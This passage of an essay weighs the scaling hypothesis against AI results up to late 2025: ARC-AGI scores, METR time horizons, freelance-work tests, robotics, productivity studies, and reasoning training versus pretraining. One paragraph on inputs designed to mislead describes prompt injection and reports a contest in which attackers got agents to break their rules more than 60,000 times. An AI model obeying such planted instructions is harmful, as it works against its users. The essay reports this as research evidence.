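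But the price soon fell. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per puzzle. A similar score from o3 had cost about fifty times as much eleven months earlier.

### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, but gave no further details. Critics argued that this made the comparison with earlier GPT models unfair. Defenders replied that Chollet had published those puzzles for training, and that o3's score came from private puzzles with different rules.

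Both points are reasonable. Practice on the public puzzles can't have given o3 the answers to the private ones, but it may have taught the model the format and the kinds of rule Chollet liked to use. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this practice, so nobody could say how much it had helped. o3's score was legitimate under the rules, but the jump from 5% to 75.7% probably overstates how much its general ability had improved. OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested.

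Later models may have had similar help. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green and magenta while solving a puzzle. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It believed this helped models on both versions of the test, but could not say how much or whether developers had included the puzzles on purpose.

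### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025

In March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. Chollet had written in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would still score over 95% without practice.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score in December 2025 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | About $30 |
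| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |

The contest limited how much computing each entry could use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part. According to IntuitionLabs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released later that month, also passed 50%. The best systems could therefore solve a little over half of the puzzles at the scoring date. Later, in 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to IntuitionLabs. ARC Prize also began testing models that year on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games.

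### Did ARC show a limit of language models?

Chollet published ARC in 2019 without saying when machines would solve it, so there is no forecast to check. After o3's ARC results, he wrote that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got o3's score by putting more compute into GPT-4.

Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores a huge number of small programs learned from human text. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits and runs it. This works well for familiar tasks, but a puzzle with a new rule requires a new program, which the model has to assemble from parts. Chollet thought that o3 did this by searching through many possible sequences of written steps, while another model rated how promising they were. He said this was speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

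Some much simpler systems support his view that size was not the obstacle. He noted that programs that tried many combinations of basic operations had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, with 1/25,000 as many parameters as GPT-3. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, scored 20% without pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with a new random network and spends about 20 minutes on a gaming card adjusting it to find the shortest description of the examples.

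But these systems can only solve puzzles of this type, so they are poor evidence about the route to general intelligence. The general-purpose systems that did best on ARC were still large language models, including o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. "Architecture" is also an odd word for what had changed, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3 was the same broad kind of network as GPT-4. OpenAI had trained it differently and let it work for much longer on each answer.

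The newer methods also seem to depend on a good base model. Poetiq's system, which has the model repeatedly propose, check and improve an answer, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. ARC Prize found that such external loops brought meaningful gains with the leading models of late 2025, but only if the model already knew enough about the subject. If that is right, pretraining supplied knowledge that the search needed, even though pretraining alone had achieved little on ARC.

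Chollet was right about what he specifically ruled out, because making the models of 2019 to 2023 larger did not solve his puzzles. GPT-4.5's score makes it hard to argue that they only needed to be slightly larger. This fits the weak scaling hypothesis better than the strong one. It doesn't show that language models were the wrong starting point, since developers raised the score from 5% to 75.7% within a year by adding to them. Measuring how much the size of the base model contributed would require giving o3's training to models of very different sizes and comparing their scores, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

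## What was still missing at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, language models could write gold-medal Olympiad proofs and solve most of the puzzles Chollet had published in 2019. They still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the best test of paid work. They needed thousands of times more text than a child does, and their parameters kept nothing from one conversation to the next. General-purpose robots could do some chores, but not reliably.

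Believers in scale had expected larger models to help with most of these weaknesses, but they rarely said by when, so few of their claims can be judged right or wrong. Scale helped with some weaknesses much more than others. The length of the software tasks that models could complete rose about two thousandfold after GPT-3, while their resistance to deliberately misleading inputs improved only slowly.

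### Long tasks

Gwern thought human-level text prediction would be enough for any writing job. His follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, added that a larger version of Gato should be able to write programs, fill in web forms and spreadsheets, and control robots. The model's owner might then prefer to sell "employees" rather than text.

Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and can't fix its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

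The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it estimates the time.
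2. It has the model attempt each task six times.
3. It fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

One of the longer tasks takes a specialist about eight hours and involves using a graphics chip to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has roughly an even chance of completing tasks of that length. When it succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person, so the horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long the model works.

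GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time, but its reliability varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it had the longest 50% horizon METR had published by the scoring date: 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success, its horizon was only 27 minutes. The S-curve that passes through both figures is

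chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 289)^0.585)

where *t* is the human time in minutes. It also gives a rough idea of what to expect on shorter and longer tasks.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

These figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers explained that the 80% figure is even less reliable, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit short and long tasks separately (METR, 2026). Getting better at very long tasks can therefore shorten a model's 80% horizon. This may be why OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes) than Opus 4.5 but a much shorter 50% horizon.

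When METR (2026) repeated the measurement in January with more tasks, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take at least eight hours. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

The growth in the horizon over time is much clearer than any single estimate of it. METR put GPT-3's horizon at about nine seconds, so the horizon doubled about 11 times in five and a half years. After the scoring date, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

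### From tidy tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark the results. Most jobs are messier and depend on knowledge that an outsider doesn't have. In a small comparison, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in a piece of software. If that ratio is typical, the horizon of Opus 4.5 corresponds to 15 minutes to an hour of work by someone who already knows the code.

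Automatic marking also makes models look more useful than they are. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, because it lacked things like documentation or adequate tests of its own.

The horizon varies even more between kinds of work. On tasks where a model must look at a screen and click, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, but Ramez Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

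The most direct test of whether AI could do paid work at the scoring date was the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. Its researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

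The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Many failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open, videos that were far too short, or a house that looked different from one picture to the next.

By the curve above, Opus 4.5 should complete almost 40% of software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. Comparing this with the Remote Labor Index is unfair in some ways, because the agents were different and much of the freelance work was visual, a known weakness. We can therefore learn little from the index about Gwern's claim, which concerned only writing jobs. But the index does show that it would be misleading to read METR's figure as the length of job a client could hand over.

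AI models were still weak at judgement and organisation in 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In August, Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was clearly far from organising a whole wedding.

### Learning after release

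People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters stop changing when its developer finishes training, so they are the same for the thousandth customer as for the first.

Developers keep the parameters fixed for several reasons. Millions of people share the same copy of a model, and storing and running a separate version for each would cost much more. Training a network on new material can also damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. And if a model keeps changing after release, its developer can't be sure that earlier test results still hold. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from people on Twitter, who taught it to post racist messages within a day.

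By 2025, developers had some substitutes for learning through practice. Google's Gemini models could take about a million tokens of text into account at once, enough for several long books and about 500 times as many as GPT-3. Chatbots could also save notes about a user and read them later. In June 2025, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said he thought such notes were a poor replacement for practice. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending that student away, and giving the next student written advice.

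*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tried to measure what models still lacked by scoring them on ten groups of human mental abilities. GPT-4 got 27% overall and GPT-5 got 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper treats very long prompts and searches through saved text as workarounds, but anyone who counts them as memory would give a higher score.

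Gwern forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that continual learning would happen "naturally when training online", on new data as it arrives. He later graded this as supported by research but not used in practice. Some research does support it. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that large pretrained networks forgot less than small ones when trained on one task after another.

The second half of that claim is slightly too strong. In September 2025, the company Cursor described how it retrained its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. It did this several times a day, based on which suggestions people accepted. But the model did one narrow job with immediate feedback, and it learned from all users together rather than separately from each person's work.

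Gwern's forecast is more untested than wrong, because the leading developers had not met his condition. Scale had also not removed the practical obstacles to meeting it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence, which treats such games as a test of learning within a session.

### Learning from as little as a child

Gwern also expected larger networks to need fewer examples. He wrote that the bigger the network and the problem, "the faster it learns", and called this one of the "blessings of scale". Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models reached a given loss after fewer tokens.

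Brown and colleagues pointed out that few-shot learning worked only after pretraining on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The table assumes that a token is about three-quarters of a word.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of a child's exposure |
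|---|---|---|
| Child up to 13 | At most 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | About 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, 2025 | About 27 trillion | 270,000 |

Qwen3 could do much more than GPT-3, and developers used more training text because it was the cheapest way to improve a model. The increase therefore doesn't mean that models had become worse at learning. A fairer test is how much text a larger model would need to match an older one.

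DeepMind's 2022 formula for the loss implies that size alone comes nowhere near closing the gap between the amount of data GPT-3 used and the amount a child gets. It estimates GPT-3's loss at about 2.00 nats. If the model had unlimited parameters, the formula's parameter term would disappear, and the model would reach the same loss with about 140 billion tokens. That is almost half of what OpenAI used and about a thousand times what a child gets. The formula describes networks trained in the usual way, so a better training method could narrow the gap much more than size would.

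LeCun objects to comparing only words. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. This estimate doesn't settle the comparison, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Evolution may also have given children abilities that a network has to learn from data.

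Results from the BabyLM contest suggest that part of the gap comes from how researchers train models. Some of the best entries in 2023, trained on at most 100 million words, did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions. However, those tests focused on grammar and basic language understanding, and better training methods can't teach a model historical facts that aren't in its training text.

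In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But it used special software from OpenAI, and the test measured learning during play, not the amount of pretraining.

### Robots

In 2020, Gwern thought that robotics had been held back by weak methods for learning from unlabelled data, and that developers would be able to use large pretrained models to give robots an understanding of the world. By 2025, the leading companies were building robots in much this way. They took a model trained on text and pictures, then trained it further on recordings of robots at work until it could turn a camera image and an instruction into movements.

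Robots had improved but were still slow and unreliable. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed one that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't seen before, though it made many mistakes. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge that year, contestants' programs controlled a simulated robot as it attempted 50 household chores. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

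Companies were also starting to use or sell humanoid robots. Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, which is real work but repeats the same few movements. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO. The company planned to have a person control NEO remotely for chores it couldn't yet do alone.

Scaling was easier for text than for robots because people had already put trillions of words on the internet. There is no similar collection of robot movements, so companies have to record them, often with a person guiding the robot's arms.

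Speed was another obstacle. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* had warned that a robot can't wait for a dense model with 100 billion parameters to decide on each movement. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, had 3.3 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-3, and sent commands up to 50 times a second. The largest models could help with planning, but they couldn't control a robot's arms directly.

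In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

### Inputs designed to mislead

A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. In 2022 Gwern expected this problem to disappear in the largest vision models without any special technique.

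He based this on a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. A network can memorise *n* training examples with roughly *n* parameters. To fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, it needs roughly *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. For pictures, *d* may be in the thousands, so the networks of the time could have been too small. But the theorem doesn't show that training a large enough network will make it smooth.

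Gwern himself later graded the forecast "not yet proven". Brian Bartoldson and colleagues tested the idea in 2024, and the results were not encouraging. They worked out scaling laws for networks trained to resist altered versions of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, one of the tests in Steinhardt's contest. Their best network classified 74% of the altered pictures correctly, up from the record of 66.6% in June 2022. But they predicted from their scaling laws that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that getting much closer to that by scaling would be impractical.

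People also scored no higher than about 90% on these pictures, because some of the changes made the picture look like something else. Flaws in the test therefore explain part of the predicted limit, but not the gap between 74% and 90%.

Language models have a similar weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may follow them. In July 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues described a contest in which people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attackers could usually get an agent to misbehave within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant, which is direct evidence that scale would not solve the problem, at least for models trained as they were in 2025.

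### Productivity and jobs

If language models could do a large share of people's work, this would eventually appear in economic statistics, though Finnveden had warned that it might take years. By the end of 2025, economists had found clear gains in some workplaces, but they disagreed about whether AI had affected employment.

One of the best-known positive results came from customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers as their company introduced a tool that suggested replies. With it, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

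Studies of programmers gave conflicting results. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined experiments on nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. In July 2025, METR reported that AI slowed down 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

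Both results could be true. METR's developers already knew their code well, so AI helped them less, and they spent time checking and correcting what it wrote. The larger experiments counted completed tasks, which may have become smaller. METR's study was also small and used tools from early 2025. Its most useful finding may be that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, because many productivity claims rely on asking people how much time they saved.

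The disagreement about employment is more serious. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release.

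Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that, from late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% fall in their employment would barely change the national mix of occupations. The Danish data ended in 2024 and mainly covered people who already had jobs, whose pay doesn't have to fall when a company stops hiring beginners.

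The cause of the decline remains in doubt. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to allow for these factors by comparing occupations within the same company, and still found the decline when they left out technology firms. But it began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most employers could have reorganised their work around it, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

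In November 2026, after the scoring date, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

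## How much of the progress came from scale

By the end of 2025, developers had trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's training compute. They had also added training on human ratings and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they had models write out their reasoning, use extra computation while answering, and use tools. Many forecasts from 2020 and 2021 came true partly because of these additions, which the forecasters mostly hadn't described.

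At the sizes developers had tried, pretraining alone did not produce the best results of 2025 in mathematics or programming. This counts against the strong scaling hypothesis if it means that pretraining larger networks on more text is enough. But in 2020 Gwern described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks. That broader version fits the record much better, but it is also harder to refute because it is unclear how much invention "simple" allows.

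### What developers added to GPT-3

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Training on human ratings teaches it to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
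2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

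InstructGPT is good evidence that size doesn't make a model helpful, but it is weak evidence about what makes a model capable. The results don't show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks with a careful prompt, so the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. It even lowered scores on tests such as DROP and HellaSwag, and OpenAI had to mix in some ordinary pretraining to limit the losses.

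The other additions did improve results on hard problems. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately can work out very little first. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can build on each one. At first, people got models to do this by putting worked solutions in the prompt, as Google did with Minerva.

A reasoning model learns to write useful steps by trial and error. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As Sutskever explains, the simplest version of this method scores the whole attempt once and applies that score to every step, so the model learns nothing until the attempt is finished.

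Developers can also use more test-time compute on each question by letting a model write for longer or taking a vote among many answers. They can let the model run programs and use the results, too.

The table shows how these additions affected models whose size stayed the same. The figures come from the models' developers. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students.

| Addition | Model | Test | Without | With |
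|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in the prompt | PaLM | School arithmetic | 18% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | DeepSeek-V3, which became R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Voting among 64 answers | R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Running Python programs | OpenAI's o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% |

R1-Zero's result is the most informative, because the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. But the effect of the training is hard to separate from the effect of test-time compute, which rose greatly as R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

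DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1, its finished reasoning model, cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. An increase in compute this small can't explain such a large gain, so the method must have mattered.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of more pretraining

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its "largest and best model for chat". The model had the usual post-training but did not reason at length before answering, so it is the nearest thing to a public test of what much more pretraining could do. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips.

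OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.5 had broader knowledge, hallucinated less and followed users' intent better. OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% of everyday requests and 63% of professional ones. The company also published scores for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
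| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was far better than o3-mini at recalling facts and far worse at mathematics and programming. That is roughly what we would expect if pretraining mainly adds knowledge and reasoning training mainly teaches a model to use it. But the division isn't complete, since GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, got four times as many AIME problems right as GPT-4o.

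GPT-4.5 also compared badly on price. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for the original GPT-4o and $4.40 for o3-mini. Programmers were among the most valuable customers, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He called this "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers in July.

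The scaling trend may have held even though GPT-4.5 disappointed commercially. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated the trend from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so differences in method should have had little effect. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, its benchmark scores were on or above the extrapolated line.

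That assumption would put GPT-4.5's compute at five to six times that of the largest Llama model, which is a modest extrapolation. The main uncertainty is the compute figure, because OpenAI hasn't published one. If tmychow is right, GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected for its compute, but by then developers had found a much cheaper way to improve models.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

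GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks but probably used less compute in its final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training required far less additional compute, because until about September 2024 developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

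Epoch gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that this tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and that it varies between benchmarks.

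OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch thinks it didn't because experiments on larger models take more time and compute, good training problems were scarce, and Anthropic was winning customers with its coding models.

Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. Researchers use these experiments to find better methods, so progress can depend more on compute even when the final run is smaller.

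The cheap gains from reasoning training could not last long. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of the pretraining budget, it matches that budget in eight months, and further increases become expensive. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. xAI had already described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being on the scale of pretraining.

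Outside analysts largely agree that OpenAI built several successive models on the same pretrained model, though the company hasn't confirmed it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of progress entirely to later training. AI Futures Project also thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share a base, and its best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's. If o3 does share GPT-4o's base, OpenAI went from GPT-4o's 5% on ARC to o3's 75.7% without a larger pretrained model.

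### Amodei's case that it is all scaling

Dario Amodei, who led research on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, thinks believers in scale should have expected reasoning models. He explained this view in an interview in February 2026, after the scoring date (Patel, in *Dario Amodei*). In a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he had argued that clever techniques matter very little compared with seven basic ingredients.

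Dario Amodei has argued that progress depends mainly on compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that continues to reward improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or achieving a goal, and two methods for keeping the calculations stable. On this view, reinforcement learning added a second source of gains while pretraining continued to bring its own. Amodei said that Anthropic's scores on a wide variety of tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, much as they had with pretraining.

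GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and did much better. Amodei expects a similar improvement from reinforcement learning, which began with competition mathematics and spread to programming and then to other work. He said the goal is not to teach every skill separately.

In 2020, Gwern's essay named PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as an example of the simple algorithms OpenAI was relying on, and OpenAI later used PPO for InstructGPT. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Amodei added reinforcement learning to the hypothesis after the technique had succeeded.

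One weakness of Amodei's argument is that he treats finding a good objective as a detail. PPO dates from 2017 and GPT-3 from 2020, but OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024. If researchers needed four years to find a way to apply reinforcement learning to written reasoning, they were doing more than adding compute. His 2017 document is also less useful than a published forecast would be, because readers can't check what he predicted.

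Patel raised a different objection with Amodei, which Patel tentatively attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection was that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars of special training to use Excel or a web browser, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but he guessed that it wouldn't matter. He said pretraining was something between human learning and evolution, since evolution gives people a head start that a network with random parameters lacks.

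### Marcus's case that scaling failed

Gary Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite investments of about half a trillion dollars. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, larger networks would be enough. On his reading, a method that improves results more than a tenfold increase in pretraining does is therefore the kind of invention that should have been unnecessary.

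The low cost of R1's reasoning training supports him on this point. Comparisons like those in Sara Hooker's paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which Dubach summarises in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, also support him, but to a lesser extent. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion.

Parameter counts exaggerate this difference. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Llama still did better. Falcon wasn't too large for its training text, since it had about 19 tokens per parameter, almost the same as Chinchilla, so Llama's gain came from better text and methods.

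Marcus also wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the time had come for neurosymbolic AI (his hybrid of networks and symbolic rules), world models and an understanding of causes. That doesn't follow from the failure of pretraining alone. R1-Zero is a public example in which DeepSeek let an ordinary language model develop its own way of reasoning and used a simple program to check the answers. Tool use is closer to what Marcus wanted, but it added much less than reinforcement learning in the comparisons above.

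### DeepSeek's case for a strong base model

DeepSeek's researchers think that pretraining and reinforcement learning both matter, because reinforcement learning works best on a model that is already capable. Their January 2025 paper on R1 compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 when trained by reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead to imitate solutions written by R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

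They concluded that the larger model had found ways of reasoning that the smaller one could not easily find on its own, and that further progress might require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning. Jason Wei and colleagues had found a similar dependence on size in 2022. Putting worked solutions in the prompt helped models of about 100 billion parameters but did little for much smaller ones.

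In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each model had one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many or more. This suggests that the training had mostly made models better at choosing among approaches they could already produce.

The evidence suggests that a better base model makes the later training more productive, but the additions also work on smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model's 47.0% was far above GPT-4o's score, and human ratings helped InstructGPT at 1.3 billion parameters. In May 2025, Nvidia researchers reported that longer reinforcement learning had enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve some problems that its base model never solved.

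This weaker claim explains the public results best. Pretraining supplied knowledge and a range of approaches, and a new method made models much better at using them. Amodei may still be right that further progress will come mainly from scaling both stages, but that would not make the new method a product of scale.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever had been one of Gwern's main examples of a believer in scale. In November 2025, by then running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

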